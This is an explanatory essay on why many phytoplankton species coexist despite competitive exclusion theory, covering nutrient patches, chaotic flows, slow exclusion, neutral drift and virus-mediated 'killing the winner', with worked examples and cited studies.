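The models of competition for three or more nutrients assume that each nutrient has the same concentration throughout the lake. But most algae are far smaller than a millimetre, so small-scale differences in concentration can matter to them. *The Role of Diatom Nanostructures in Biasing Diffusion to Improve Uptake* reports that dissolved nutrient concentrations in the eastern English Channel differed by factors of 2 to 160 between points 5 to 45 cm apart. Most of the water had a fairly even background level, and the extremes were hotspots about a centimetre across.

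Such differences can keep species apart only if they last. Molecular diffusion alone would smooth out a centimetre-sized hotspot in about twenty hours, and stirring shortens that. An alga that divides once a day can feed on the hotspot, but the hotspot disappears before the alga can replace a competitor there. Larger patches last longer. In their paper on the inverted paradox, Behrenfeld and colleagues estimate that surface ocean water mixes over about one kilometre in a day, although the diffusivity they quote, 1,000 m² per second, implies about ten kilometres. Spreading by diffusion grows with the square root of time, so if water mixes over one kilometre in the first day, a patch 3 km wide would last about ten days. Ocean eddies a hundred kilometres across can hold their water together for weeks or months. Except for the eddies, these lifetimes are estimated from the physics of mixing,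 not measured by following a patch of one species until it dispersed.

### Hutchinson's doubts about niches in the water

Hutchinson had already dismissed the light gradient and the wind's spiral currents as sources of enough separate niches. He granted that the upper water of a lake may always have some layering by day, but thought such slight differences with depth hardly mattered, because the paradox concerns many species in one small volume.

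His paper contains the distinction that later explanations need. He called a habitat homogeneously diverse for an organism if its patches are small compared with the organism's range, and heterogeneously diverse if some patches are larger. A wood is homogeneously diverse for most birds, whereas stands of trees scattered over open country are heterogeneously diverse.

Later evidence on light partly supports him. Behrenfeld and colleagues compared DNA from the ocean surface with DNA from the deeper layer where chlorophyll peaks, using 124 mostly tropical and subtropical stations. Excluding the rarest species, at least 98 per cent of those in the deep layer also occurred at the surface, but among the larger cells the dominant species often differed between the two depths. *Co-existence in phytoplankton*, a thesis that tests Hutchinson's solutions on lake data, found that four large diatoms were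 abundant at different light levels and intensities of mixing. Light also varies in colour, and *Niche differentiation in the light spectrum promotes coexistence of phytoplankton species* treats this variation as a source of separate niches. If species absorb different colours, light counts as several resources, which raises the limit on the number of species that can coexist at equilibrium.

### Recovery or delay

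Patches might stop exclusion or only slow it down, and a water sample can't show which. The invasion growth rate can, if one calculates it for the whole lake. Snyder and Chesson (2004), in *How the Spatial Scales of Dispersal, Competition, and Environmental Heterogeneity Interact*, give the rule:

regional growth = average local growth + covariance of local growth and relative density

Movement only redistributes individuals, so a species' growth over a region is the average of its local growth, weighted by where the individuals live. Suppose a rare alga multiplies by 1.4 a week in one half of a lake and by 0.4 in the other. If it is spread evenly, it multiplies by 0.9 a week on average and eventually disappears. If four fifths of its cells are in the better half, it multiplies by 0.8 × 1.4 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.2. The difference, 0.3, is the covariance between local growth and relative density,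 which is the species' density at a place divided by its average density over the region.

An established species also gathers in good places, but it crowds them, and its regional growth settles at 1. A rare species recovers if its regional growth is above 1. Snyder and Chesson developed their theory for plants in fixed surroundings, such as patches of different soil, and showed that a varied environment can help two species coexist even if the same places suit both. Their rule for adding up growth also holds for drifting patches.

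A test of coexistence has to cover the whole region because a species can be present in a place where it is losing. *Impacts of temporal variation on apparent competition and coexistence in open ecosystems* (Holt and Barfield, 2003) models two prey species that share a predator. A steady inflow keeps the weaker prey present, and a large enough inflow feeds so many predators that the stronger prey dies out.

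In some spatial simulations, competitive exclusion is only delayed. *Aggregated Distribution as an Explanation for the Paradox of Plankton* found that competitors coexist longer if their offspring settle only in neighbouring cells of a grid. *The paradox of enrichment in phytoplankton by induced competitive interactions* describes species that coexist for a very long time when nutrients are scarce, although the mathematics still predicts a single survivor. The results were similar whether individuals interacted with their neighbours or with the whole population, so slow growth, rather than space, seems to have kept the species together.

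### Patches that favour different species

Richerson, Armstrong and Goldman (1970), in *Contemporaneous Disequilibrium, a New Hypothesis to Explain the "Paradox of the Plankton"*, took replicated samples from Castle Lake in California. They found that many species were very patchy, although the upper layer of a lake mixes continuously and would be expected to offer only one niche or a few. They proposed that mixing is slow enough, compared with the growth of algae, for many patches to exist at once, each favouring a different species, but that it breaks up each patch before one species can exclude the others. Different species are therefore favoured at the same time in different patches, rather than one after another as the seasons change, as Hutchinson had suggested.

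Suppose that half of the patches favour species 1 and half favour species 2, and that the favoured species' growth rate is higher by 0.1 per day. After ten days the patches mix and new ones form. The cells in each patch use up that patch's own nutrients, so every patch produces the same number of cells whichever species it contains. When species 1 is established, it therefore multiplies equally in every patch. If a few cells of species 2 are then added, each leaves on average 2.72 times as many descendants as a cell of species 1 in half of the patches and 0.37 times as many in the other half. The average is 1.54 times as many, so species 2 increases. Species 1 also increases when it is rare.

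Alternating between these conditions over time would produce no net growth, because successive gains and losses multiply, and 2.72 × 0.37 is about 1. Patches that exist side by side add their cells to a common pool, so the large gain in one patch outweighs the loss in the other.

| Lifetime of a patch | Gain of the rare species at each mixing | The same gain per day | Smallest share of the water that must favour a species |
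|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5% | 0.005 | 48% |
| 10 days | 54% | 0.043 | 27% |
| 30 days | tenfold | 0.077 | 5% |

Being rare is no longer an advantage if the whole lake shares the same shortage. Patches where the species grow better then produce more cells, and both species average over the same patches whether they are rare or common. If 51 per cent of the water favours species 1 and 49 per cent favours species 2, species 2 declines. With ten-day patches, it falls from equal numbers to one in a billion in about 31 years, close to the 28 years for two species that take regular turns.

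The Castle Lake samples show patches of algae, but not whether each patch depleted its own nutrients or whether the water itself was patchy. According to *Hypothesis for origin of planktonic patchiness*, grazing by small crustaceans, combined with movement, can produce patches of algae in a uniform environment. Patches formed this way need not favour different species.

### A lake with one bay

Space can also protect a species that is the weaker competitor everywhere, provided it spreads better. Consider a lake with a main basin and a bay of equal volume. Alga A competes better for scarce nutrients, and alga B moves about more. Each year has four steps:

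1. In spring a flood washes all the algae out of the bay.
2. Of the cells in the basin, 0.1 per cent of A's and 1 per cent of B's then drift into the bay. Nutrients are plentiful there, and both species multiply equally fast until the bay is full.
3. In summer nutrients run short in the basin, and the ratio of B to A there halves.
4. In autumn the wind exchanges a tenth of the basin's water for water from the bay.

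Suppose B is rare, with a small share x of the basin in spring. Its cells are ten times as likely as A's to arrive in the bay, so it gets a share of about 10x there, while its share of the basin falls to 0.5x. After the exchange its share of the basin is 0.9 × 0.5x + 0.1 × 10x = 1.45x, so it grows by 45 per cent a year. If A is rare instead, with a share y, it gets only 0.1y in the bay, but its share of the basin doubles to 2y. After the exchange it has 0.9 × 2y + 0.1 × 0.1y = 1.81y. Both species therefore increase when rare, and B settles at 10 per cent of the basin each spring and 53 per cent of the bay each summer.

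| Conditions | Yearly growth factor of B when rare | Yearly growth factor of A when rare | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 1.45 | 1.81 | Stable coexistence |
| Both species drift equally well | 0.55 | 1.90 | A alone |
| Exchange of 3% of the water | 0.79 | 1.94 | A alone |
| Exchange of 60% of the water | 6.20 | 0.86 | B alone |

B's gain from the bay shrinks as B becomes common, since it can't occupy more than the whole bay. That limit creates the advantage when rare. Coexistence also requires incomplete mixing, and with these numbers both species persist only if the exchange is between about 5 and 53 per cent. Without the floods, A would outcompete B in the bay as well, and the exchange of water would change only how fast B declined.

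### Threads in a chaotic current

Satellite images show plankton blooms drawn out into long, thin threads. Scheuring, Károlyi and colleagues, in *Competing Populations in Flows with Chaotic Mixing*, worked out how this affects competition in the wake of an obstacle, such as an island in a strong current. Eddies break away from the obstacle at regular intervals, but particles drifting through them follow chaotic paths. Most particles soon leave the wake, but some spend a long time near orbits that never leave it. The number remaining falls at an escape rate κ. The current stretches any patch of algae lengthwise and squeezes it sideways at a rate λ, until the algae lie along threads that form a fractal, a pattern with detail at ever finer scales. Its dimension d is 2 − κ/λ, which lies between that of a line (1) and that of a filled surface (2).

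Cells inside a thread have used up their nutrients, so a thread grows only at its edges. If ε is its width and v is the speed at which reproduction, less deaths, moves an edge outwards, then

dε/dt = cv − λε

Here c is a geometrical factor, equal to 2 when both edges are free. The number of cells N is proportional to ε to the power 2 − d, which gives

dN/dt = −κN + q(2 − d)v N^(−β), with β = (d − 1)/(2 − d)

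where q is a constant. (The paper's closing discussion has the fraction for β upside down, but the derivation gives this form.) In well-mixed water the growth term would be proportional to N. Here it becomes larger as N becomes smaller, because thinner threads follow more of the fractal's detail and have a longer total edge. If κ is 0.5 and λ is 1 per day, d is 1.5 and β is 1. A population one tenth the size then produces ten times as many new cells and loses a tenth as many to the current. A weaker species that becomes rare enough must therefore increase, even if the other is fully established.

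This can't hold for very small populations. In the example, growth per cell rises a hundredfold when the population falls to a tenth, and no alga can divide that fast. The equation has no such limit because the edge moves at the same speed however thin the thread is. In reality, the advantage must level off when cells reach their maximum growth rate.

The equation also leaves out how the two species block each other's access to fresh water. Scheuring and colleagues therefore added the probability p₁ that species 1 occupies a given edge of a thread:

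p₁ = z^α/(z^α + ω)

where z is the ratio of species 1 to species 2, and α and ω are constants. Comparing the two species' growth shows that species 1 gains on species 2 whenever

(v₁/(ωv₂)) × z^(α−1) > 1

The exponent α determines whether a rare species recovers. If α is 1, z drops out, so the same species gains in any mixture and the threads can change only the speed of exclusion. If α is less than 1, the left side increases as species 1 becomes rarer, so a rare species recovers. If α is greater than 1, a rare species declines.

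To find α, the team simulated a simple rule that stretches and cuts a square of water and discards whatever extends past the edge. One species spread three times as far as the other at each step. The fitted α was about 0.82, and five different starting mixtures all led to the same steady state. In that state, the species that spread farther is about four times as common as the other, as calculated from the fitted values. When a species is a hundred times rarer than in the steady state, its per-capita growth rate is 2.3 times its competitor's.

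Other simulations placed individuals on a grid and used various rules for which species wins a contested square. In some of these, one species died out, and α was then greater than 1. In simulations of flow past an obstacle, the same rules always led to coexistence, perhaps because of the layer of water around the obstacle. Coexistence in this theory therefore requires both chaotic stirring and a current that keeps bringing fresh nutrients and carrying cells away. Scheuring and colleagues argue that large bodies of water are open in this sense over the lifetime of a cell, but a small closed lake may not be.

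### Hundreds of body lengths between cells

Behrenfeld, Bisson and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Phytoplankton community structuring in the absence of resource-based competitive exclusion* that neighbouring cells are on average 380 body lengths apart in the ocean's poorest water and 130 in its richest. In Hakai Magazine's *Why Are There So Many Kinds of Phytoplankton?*, Behrenfeld says that if a cell were the size of a tree's root ball, the next one would be kilometres away. But for a root ball two metres wide, the estimates give 260 to 760 metres.

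Each cell lowers the nutrient concentration around it. At a distance r from the centre of a cell of radius R, the shortage is at most a fraction R/r of the background concentration. This limit is 20 per cent at five radii, where the oceanographer David Siegel set the edge of a cell's "sphere of influence" in 1998, and just over 0.1 per cent at 400 cell diameters. Edward Hulburt had calculated that these zones would mostly overlap only above about 100 million of the larger cells per litre, at least a hundred times more than he found anywhere except in two shallow estuaries. He concluded that species in most natural waters cannot affect one another by competing for nutrients, and that this resolves Hutchinson's paradox.

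Ward (2024), in *How phytoplankton compete for nutrients despite vast intercellular separation*, replied that the size of the zone doesn't matter, because what counts is how fast nutrients flow through it. He compared a cell with the spillway of Lake Berryessa in California, a drain 22 metres wide that can lower a lake of 80 million square metres by a metre in 16 hours. For P cells per cubic metre and a nutrient with molecular diffusivity D, the time to halve the concentration is

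ln 2/(4πRDP)

For *Prochlorococcus*, the most abundant alga in the ocean, R is 0.3 micrometres and P can reach 100 billion. With D = 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ m² per second, the result is 22 minutes, although the cells are about 400 diameters apart. Real uptake is slower, because nutrients must cross the cell membrane and the cell must process them. But even if uptake were much slower, the cells could still strip the water of nutrients within days. Ward also pointed out that only uptake by phytoplankton can explain the low nutrient levels across the subtropical ocean.

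The disagreement concerns two kinds of competition. In interference, individuals obstruct each other directly, as when a tree occupies ground that another would need. Exploitation only requires that they draw on the same supply. Wide spacing mostly rules out interference between algae, but the theory of competitive exclusion needs only exploitation. Behrenfeld and colleagues accept in the 2022 paper that all cells experience the same background concentration and that a bloom lowers it for every species. If so, the species that can live at the lowest background level still has the advantage, however far apart the cells are.

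An earlier simulation by Behrenfeld and colleagues also gives rare species no advantage. It began with 200 species that divided at rates from 0.6 to 1 doubling per day, in a population of 10,000 individuals. Each day predators removed the surplus at random, and the slower species gradually disappeared, which the researchers call trophic exclusion. Every two and a half days, a species that doubles 0.6 times a day loses half its numbers relative to one that doubles once a day, whether it is rare or common. Only species with nearly equal net growth rates last long, and which of them remain then depends on chance.

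Ward's calculation is also relevant to the patches in Castle Lake, where a rare species benefits only if the cells in each patch use up that patch's nutrients before the water mixes. He estimates that even cells 20 micrometres across can halve the nutrients within days if they are abundant enough, so a patch that lasts ten days could meet this condition.

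## Exclusion so slow that it looks like coexistence

Two species can share a lake for decades even if nothing helps either of them recover when it becomes rare. An ecologist who samples the lake finds both species every year, as in stable coexistence. Suppose one species' growth rate is 0.0001 per day lower than the other's. In ten years its share of their combined population falls from 50 to 41 per cent, which ordinary year-to-year variation would easily hide. After about 570 years its share is one in a billion.

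If most of one species were removed, it would recover its former share under stable coexistence, but under slow exclusion it would keep declining slowly from its new share. Armitage and Jones ran this kind of test on duckweed by starting with different mixtures, but few ecologists can do the same to a lake.

### Similar growth and separate niches

Following Chesson, ecologists call a mechanism equalizing if it narrows the gap between competitors' average growth rates, and stabilizing if it gives each species an advantage when it is rare. Two quantities keep these effects apart. Let a₁₂ be how strongly an individual of species 2 holds back species 1, and likewise for the other pairs. Schreiber, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Does deterministic coexistence theory matter in a finite world?*, define the niche overlap ρ and the fitness ratio κ₁/κ₂ as

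ρ = √(a₁₂a₂₁ / a₁₁a₂₂)

κ₁/κ₂ = √(a₂₂a₂₁ / a₁₁a₁₂)

Niche overlap is 1 when competition between the species is as strong as competition within them, and it is lower when each species mainly limits itself. The fitness ratio is above 1 if species 1 suffers less from competition overall. Both species recover from rarity if

ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

An equalizing mechanism moves the fitness ratio closer to 1, while a stabilizing mechanism lowers ρ, which widens the range of ratios that allow coexistence. In the table, both species have a maximum growth rate of 0.5 per day, and the fitness ratio is the stronger competitor's fitness divided by the weaker's.

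| Niche overlap | Fitness ratio | Growth of the weaker species when rare (per day) | Result for the weaker species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | −0.025 | Down to a billionth in 2.3 years |
| 1 | 1.005 | −0.0025 | Down to a billionth in 23 years |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.04 | Down to a billionth in 1.4 years |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | +0.0275 | Recovers |

When the species' niches overlap completely, cutting the difference in their competitive ability to a tenth makes exclusion take ten times as long, but the weaker species still disappears. With an overlap of 0.9, the same kind of change can turn exclusion into stable coexistence. Equalizing the species therefore only delays exclusion unless a stabilizing mechanism is also at work.

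The same reasoning applies to competition for one resource. *Predicting the outcome of competition when fitness inequality is variable* predicts that both species persist longer if their R* values are closer and their initial growth is slower, and that chance will decide the outcome more often when populations start small.

### Huston's model of regular mortality

In the 1970s ecologists had linked high diversity to both intense and weak competition, and to both productive and unproductive habitats. Huston (1979), in *A General Hypothesis of Species Diversity*, proposed that such differences arise from how fast better competitors displace the others. He assumed that most communities never reach competitive equilibrium, because regular losses keep reducing their populations. Diversity then depends on the balance between the rate of displacement and the frequency of the losses. He thought relative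 competitive ability and the division of niches might not be particularly important under these conditions.

In this account, fertile conditions could reduce diversity, because populations that grow faster also displace each other faster. But where populations suffer frequent losses, fast growth helps them recover before the next loss, so fertility could also increase diversity.

The effect of mortality is easiest to see in the Lotka–Volterra equations, written with a ceiling K for each species:

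growth of species i per individual = r_i [1 − (N₁ + N₂)/K_i] − m

Here r_i is the maximum growth rate and m is the death rate due to the losses. Regular cuts that remove the same fraction of both species act like a constant death rate with the same average, as with the diluted bacteria of Abreu and colleagues. For example, killing half of each population every 1.7 days corresponds to m = 0.4 per day.

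If species 1 has the higher ceiling and the two maximum growth rates are equal, the species differ only in how they react to crowding. If the losses keep both populations small, there is little crowding, so this difference has little effect and exclusion slows down, even though the species themselves have not changed.

Chesson and Huntly replied that this works only when the species have nearly equal growth rates. The next table shows why. Species 1 has a maximum growth rate of 0.5 per day and a ceiling of 100, and species 2 has a ceiling of 90. Each cell gives how long the losing species takes to fall to a billionth of its numbers once its competitor is established.

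| Death rate m (per day) | Species 2 grows at up to 0.45 | at up to 0.50 | at up to 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 414 days | 373 days | 339 days |
| 0.25 | 414 days | 746 days | 10 years |
| 0.40 | 414 days | 5 years | Species 1 loses, in 2.5 years |

With equal growth rates, a death rate of 0.4 makes exclusion five times slower. If species 2 grows 10 per cent more slowly than species 1, the losses don't delay exclusion, because their direct harm to species 2 cancels the benefit of weaker competition. If species 2 grows 10 per cent faster, the losses help species 2, which replaces species 1 above a death rate of about 0.275. Exclusion is extremely slow only close to that value.

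Huston's mechanism can therefore explain long coexistence among species with similar growth rates, and some groups of plants or algae may meet this condition. But coexistence then depends on that similarity, which is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that competitive differences matter little. The losses also never restore a declining species. A loss that removes the same fraction of each species leaves their ratio unchanged, so a lasting balance between displacement and mortality needs something else, such as the arrival of new individuals.

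### Hubbell's equal competitors

Steve Hubbell, who worked on tropical forest trees, set out his neutral theory in a 2001 book. The theory assumes that every individual has the same chances of dying and reproducing, whatever its species. Abundances then change only at random. Species drift to extinction, and new ones arrive or evolve to replace them.

The simplest version is the Moran model, which geneticists use for the random spread of gene variants. A community contains a fixed number K of individuals. At each step one individual dies at random, and the offspring of another randomly chosen individual takes its place. Two species that start with half the community each do not tend to return to that split, and eventually one holds every place. *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion* (Badali and Zilman, 2020) gives the average time this takes as about K² ln 2 steps,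 or roughly 0.69 K generations of K deaths each.

If two equally competitive species each have a billion cells, random drift would take about 1.4 billion generations to eliminate one of them, or 3.8 million years at one generation a day. Equal competitors in a lake would therefore seem to coexist forever.

This requires the species to be almost exactly equal. With a constant growth disadvantage of 0.0001 per day, a species of a billion cells would fall to one cell after 570 years, long before drift had any visible effect. Drift would be faster than exclusion only if the two growth rates differed by less than about 0.000000015 per day, and no two species of algae are likely to be so well matched. Schreiber and colleagues object to neutral theory on the same ground, because it leaves out both the differences that drive exclusion and those that promote coexistence, so its estimates of persistence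 can be much too long or much too short.

Neutral theory also leaves out environmental stochasticity, the random variation in conditions such as temperature and rainfall. Shoemaker, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating the underlying structure of stochasticity into community ecology*, distinguish it from demographic stochasticity, the chance in individual births, deaths and movements. Demographic stochasticity averages out in a large population, but environmental stochasticity does not. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* cites models in which noise ends coexistence that would otherwise last, and others in which it allows coexistence where exclusion would otherwise follow.

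### A billion cells and the diatoms of Linsley Pond

Hutchinson's estimate that a billion cells face a 1 per cent risk of random extinction only after about 220 million generations comes from a footnote to his 1961 paper. It was a reply to the ecologist Lamont Cole, whose arguments he thought unrealistic for plankton. If cells are as likely to die as to divide, the probability that the species is extinct after t generations is

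p = [t/(1 + t)]^N₀

where N₀ is the starting number of cells. The fraction t/(1 + t) is the probability that one cell has no living descendants after t generations, and extinction requires this of every founding cell. After a thousand generations, about a million of the billion founding cells still have descendants, and each surviving family contains about a thousand cells on average. For large numbers the formula gives t = −N₀/ln p, from which the 220 million generations follow. For most phytoplankton, Hutchinson reckoned, that is over a million years.

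By the same formula, the risk of extinction grows quickly in small populations. A species with a thousand cells has a 1 per cent risk after 217 generations and a 50 per cent risk after about 1,440. At one division a day, those periods are about seven months and four years.

The calculation leaves out the changing environment, which Hutchinson thought should cause chance extinctions. His evidence that it had not done so in Linsley Pond came from Ruth Patrick's 1943 study of the diatoms in the pond's sediments. These diatoms must have been common together for centuries or millennia.

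Suppose two species have equal average growth rates, neither tends to recover when rare, and random conditions typically double or halve the ratio of their abundances each year. By a rough calculation, one species then falls to a hundredth of the other after about 44 years on average, and to a billionth after about 900. If the ratio typically changes threefold, the times are about 18 and 360 years. Two species that remained common together for a thousand years are therefore unlikely to have coexisted only because they were nearly equal, unless the ratio varied very little from year to year.

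This evidence has weaknesses. Hutchinson noted that the sediments formed under fairly uniform conditions, so the weather may have disturbed competition less than his explanation of diversity requires. Species may also have persisted because survivors on the lake bottom could restock the open water after a bad year. The British botanist John Lund had found that planktonic species of *Melosira* sink when the water is too calm to keep them afloat, then survive on the bottom, probably without reproducing.

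*Life-Cycle Switching and Coexistence of Species with No Niche Differentiation* models how resting stages might let two species coexist stably in the same niche. The weaker competitor can invade because the stronger one puts part of its growth into sexual reproduction and resting stages, and the weaker species' own resting stages could protect it from chance extinction. The coexistence is stable because the rare species recovers. In a sediment record, it would look the same as two equal competitors persisting with large reserves of resting stages.

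If chance extinction limited the number of species, larger lakes should hold more of them, because their populations are larger. But Hutchinson found a correlation of −0.019 between the logarithms of area and species number in fifteen Indonesian lakes, and a large Finnish survey showed no relationship either. He attributed this to the shore, where many species may live before they enter the open water. A small lake has less shore and so perhaps fewer shore species, but they reach more of its water. There would also be no relationship with area if even the smallest lakes held too many cells for random births and deaths to matter.

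### How long finite populations stay together

Every finite population eventually dies out, so even stable coexistence ends. It differs from slow exclusion in how the time to the first extinction grows with the size of the community. Badali and Zilman studied two equal species in the Lotka–Volterra equations with random births and deaths. They calculated the average time until one species is lost, starting from equal numbers, for different values of a, the strength of competition between species relative to competition within them. At a = 1, this time grows in proportion to community size, as in the Moran model. For any lower value, it grows exponentially once the community is large enough.

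They compare coexistence to a marble in a bowl. Random births and deaths shake the marble, and a species is lost when it goes over the rim. The depth of the bowl is roughly

K (1 − a) / [2(1 + a)]

and the time to extinction grows as e raised to this power. The formula is an approximation, useful mainly for showing how the result depends on K and a. At a = 1 the bowl becomes a flat trough along which the marble can drift to either end.

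The next table gives the average time, in generations, until one of two species is lost. In the first column of results, one species has a constant 1 per cent disadvantage per generation, and nothing helps a rare species recover.

| Individuals in the community | One species at a 1% disadvantage | Exactly equal species, a = 1 | Equal species, a = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 900 | 6,900 | More than 50 billion |
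| 1 million | 1,400 | 690,000 | Practically never |
| 1 billion | 2,100 | 690 million | Practically never |

A difference of 1 per cent between the two kinds of competition is therefore enough to keep equal species together for longer than any lake lasts. The benefit is weaker in small communities, where Badali and Zilman found that a pair with a slightly below 1 can lose a species sooner than a pair with a equal to 1. A small difference also helps a newcomer little. In a large community, a single individual of a new species has a probability of about 1 − a of founding a lasting population, which is only 1 per cent when a is 0.99.

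Schreiber and colleagues made a similar comparison for real plants, using measurements of seed production, germination and competition for 90 pairs of annual species from serpentine soils in California. In their model, each plant leaves a random number of offspring, and the average falls as neighbours become more crowded. Without this randomness, the model predicts exclusion for 82 pairs and stable coexistence for eight. With it, most of the 82 pairs lose a species in less than five years, and making the community larger hardly lengthens this time. The upper limit is 1/(1 − I) years, where I is the factor by which the weaker species multiplies each year when rare. If I is 0.8, the limit is five years.

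This measure assumes that the two species have been together long enough that their numbers no longer depend on how they started. By then, a losing species is usually scarce. Exclusion takes longer if the species start in equal numbers, but the time grows only with the logarithm of the population size.

For the eight other pairs, the predicted coexistence time grew exponentially with community size and exceeded 1,000 years in communities of ten individuals. These figures come from simulations of up to ten million years, and Schreiber and colleagues say checking them in nature would take hundreds to thousands of generations. The model keeps the environment constant, so it leaves out bad years, which could shorten these times, and years that favor different species, which could lengthen them.

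The study is also relevant to the dispute over how well invasion growth rates predict coexistence. Among seven of the eight coexisting pairs, the lower invasion growth rate in each pair explained about 60 per cent of the variation in coexistence time. The eighth pair never lost a species in the simulations. Coexistence times could still differ several hundredfold or more between pairs with similar rates, because their populations differed in size. When Schreiber and colleagues simulated each species alone, with its own invasion growth rate and its equilibrium population size from the two-species model, the results explained more than 99 per cent of the variation. Under random births and deaths, a species' persistence therefore depends on both how fast it recovers and how many individuals it normally has.

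### When scarcity lets the weaker species win

Chance in births and deaths has little effect on a population of a billion cells, but it matters more when a harsh season leaves far fewer. Shibasaki, Mobilia and Mitri (2020) modelled this effect in *Exclusion of the fittest predicts microbial community diversity in fluctuating environments*. Their simulated bacteria feed on nutrients and are harmed by toxins in a vessel with a constant flow of water, which could represent a gut or a river. The nutrient supply switches at random between abundant and scarce, while the toxin supply stays constant.

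The first species grows faster than the second. If the model leaves out chance in births and deaths, the first species always outcompetes the second, even when the supply keeps switching. When the model includes chance, the slower species sometimes eliminates the faster one, which Shibasaki and colleagues call "exclusion of the fittest". This is most common at intermediate sensitivity to the toxins, which keeps populations small enough for chance to matter but doesn't usually kill both species.

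The weaker species' chance of winning peaks when the supply switches at a slow, intermediate or fast pace, depending on how well the two species withstand harsh conditions. When the supply switches slowly compared with the flow of water, the community alternates between two very different sizes and spends long periods at the smaller one. When it switches fast, the community stays near one size.

Shibasaki and colleagues also simulated communities of up to ten species with randomly chosen traits, running each community 100 times without migration between runs. The survivors differed most from run to run under the conditions in which the fitter of two species was most likely to lose. If each run represents a separate pond, these differences are what ecologists call beta diversity, which can be high even if only one species survives in each pond, as long as it is not always the same one. This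 kind of chance can therefore leave different species in separate ponds, but it does not keep them together in one. In a lake, it would also require conditions harsh enough to reduce a species from billions of cells to thousands or fewer.

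## Coexistence at equilibrium through predators, viruses and dependence

Predators, viruses and vitamins can limit plankton populations, as nutrients do, and each added limiting factor raises the number of species that can persist at equilibrium. If there are enough of these factors, plankton diversity is weaker evidence that species coexist because conditions never settle. Hutchinson considered predators and vitamins in 1961, but he doubted that they could explain the diversity of real plankton.

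### A virus that infects only the better competitor

Hutchinson and MacArthur had worked out in conversation that two competing species may coexist if a predator limits one and spares the other, or if each has its own predator. The two hypothetical algae that compete for phosphate show how. Without enemies, B eliminates A because it can hold steady on less phosphate. Now add a virus that infects only B:

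dA/dt = A (f_A(R) − D)

dB/dt = B (f_B(R) − D − βV)

dV/dt = V ((m − 1)βB − δ − D)

A, B and V are the densities of the algae and the free viruses, R is the phosphate concentration, and D is the loss to outflow, again 0.3 per day. The constant β measures how readily a virus attaches to a cell, m is the number of viruses that a bursting cell releases, and δ is the rate at which free viruses decay. Each infection uses up one virus, which is why m − 1 appears. The virus population holds steady only when

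B = (δ + D) / ((m − 1)β)

*What difference does it make if viruses are strain-, rather than species-specific?* (Thingstad, Pree and colleagues, 2015) gives the same formula for bacteria. The formula contains neither B's growth rate nor the nutrient supply, so once the virus is established, extra phosphate does not make B more common. The table assumes that the formula gives a density at which B's cells hold 1 µmol of phosphate per litre of water, that the inflowing water contains 10 µmol per litre, and that burst cells return their phosphate to the water.

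| Community | Phosphate left in the water (µmol/L) | Held in B | Held in A | What a newcomer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 0.20 | 9.8 | 0 | A declines by 0.13 per day; the virus spreads |
| B and its virus | 9.0 | 1.0 | 0 | A increases by 0.60 per day |
| A alone | 0.43 | 0 | 9.6 | B increases by 0.11 per day |
| A, B and the virus | 0.43 | 1.0 | 8.6 | |

With all three present, B could grow by 0.11 per day, but the virus kills the same fraction. This equilibrium is stable. The virus spreads when B is common and dies back when B is rare. A grazer that eats both algae at the same rate would not allow them to coexist, because the alga that grows faster at the remaining phosphate level would still displace the other.

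Microbiologists call this mechanism "killing the winner". The winner is the best competitor, which need not be the most common species. Here it is B, which makes up only a tenth of the algae in the end. The mechanism also needs enough nutrients. B can become common enough to support the virus only if the inflowing water contains at least 1.2 µmol of phosphate per litre, and A can persist only above 1.43 µmol per litre.

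In Thingstad and colleagues' model, each host is a strain rather than a whole species. A virus reduces the original strain and leaves nutrients unused, a resistant mutant grows on them, and a mutant virus then attacks the resistant strain. Each round leaves less of the nutrient, and resistance slows growth, so the series eventually stops. In one example, the bacterium with the highest maximum growth rate makes up 10 per cent of the community and a slower one makes up 86 per cent. The slower one loses less growth with each mutation, and the example's numbers imply that it has nine resistant strains and the fast one has four.

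### Competition among the enemies

Competitive exclusion also applies to the viruses and grazers that attack algae. Frémont, Beckett and colleagues (2026), in *Coexistence of Photosynthetic Marine Microorganisms, Viruses and Grazers*, point out that in the simplest model a virus and a grazer that live on the same alga cannot coexist. Both persisted when the model included partly resistant algae, a death rate for each enemy that rises with its own numbers, or the delay between infection and the bursting of the cell. The delay works by producing oscillations, so in that version they do not coexist at equilibrium.

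In *‘Boom‐and‐busted’ dynamics of phytoplankton–virus interactions explain the paradox of the plankton*, Flynn, Mitra and colleagues (2022) simulated blooms that viruses cut down, suppressing algae that would otherwise have succeeded. Viruses are a limiting factor in these simulations too, but the populations fluctuate. Viruses can therefore support coexistence in a community that never reaches equilibrium, so evidence of viral control does not show that a community is at equilibrium.

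### Tests with bacteria, algae and seawater

Brockhurst, Fenton and colleagues (2006), in *The impact of phages on interspecific competition in experimental populations of bacteria*, grew *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* together for eight days, with and without phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Without phages, *P. fluorescens* dominated at 14 °C and *P. aeruginosa* at 28 °C. A phage that infected the stronger competitor made the mixture more even at both temperatures, but at 28 °C the effect lasted only a few days. The researchers called their support for the theory "equivocal". Both species survived in every culture without phages, so the experiment could not test whether phages prevent exclusion.

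A later experiment, reported by Alseth, Custodio and colleagues (2024) in *The impact of phage and phage resistance on microbial community dynamics*, came closer to exclusion. It combined *P. aeruginosa* with three other bacteria for ten days. Without phage, *P. aeruginosa* drove the others extinct or nearly so. With a phage that attacked *P. aeruginosa*, the other three generally survived, but *Acinetobacter baumannii* became dominant and *P. aeruginosa* almost disappeared. The phage then died out as its host evolved resistance. In the model of A and B, the better competitor would have returned at that point, but *P. aeruginosa* did not, perhaps because most of its resistant cells had mutations that altered a surface structure they needed to compete.

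*Cell-to-cell heterogeneity drives host–virus coexistence in a bloom-forming alga* reports a similar reversal in *Emiliania huxleyi*. The experiment kept a slow strain that carried viruses and a fast, susceptible strain on opposite sides of a membrane that let only viruses and dissolved substances through. The fast strain led for three days and then collapsed. The virus changed which strain won, but that alone is not coexistence.

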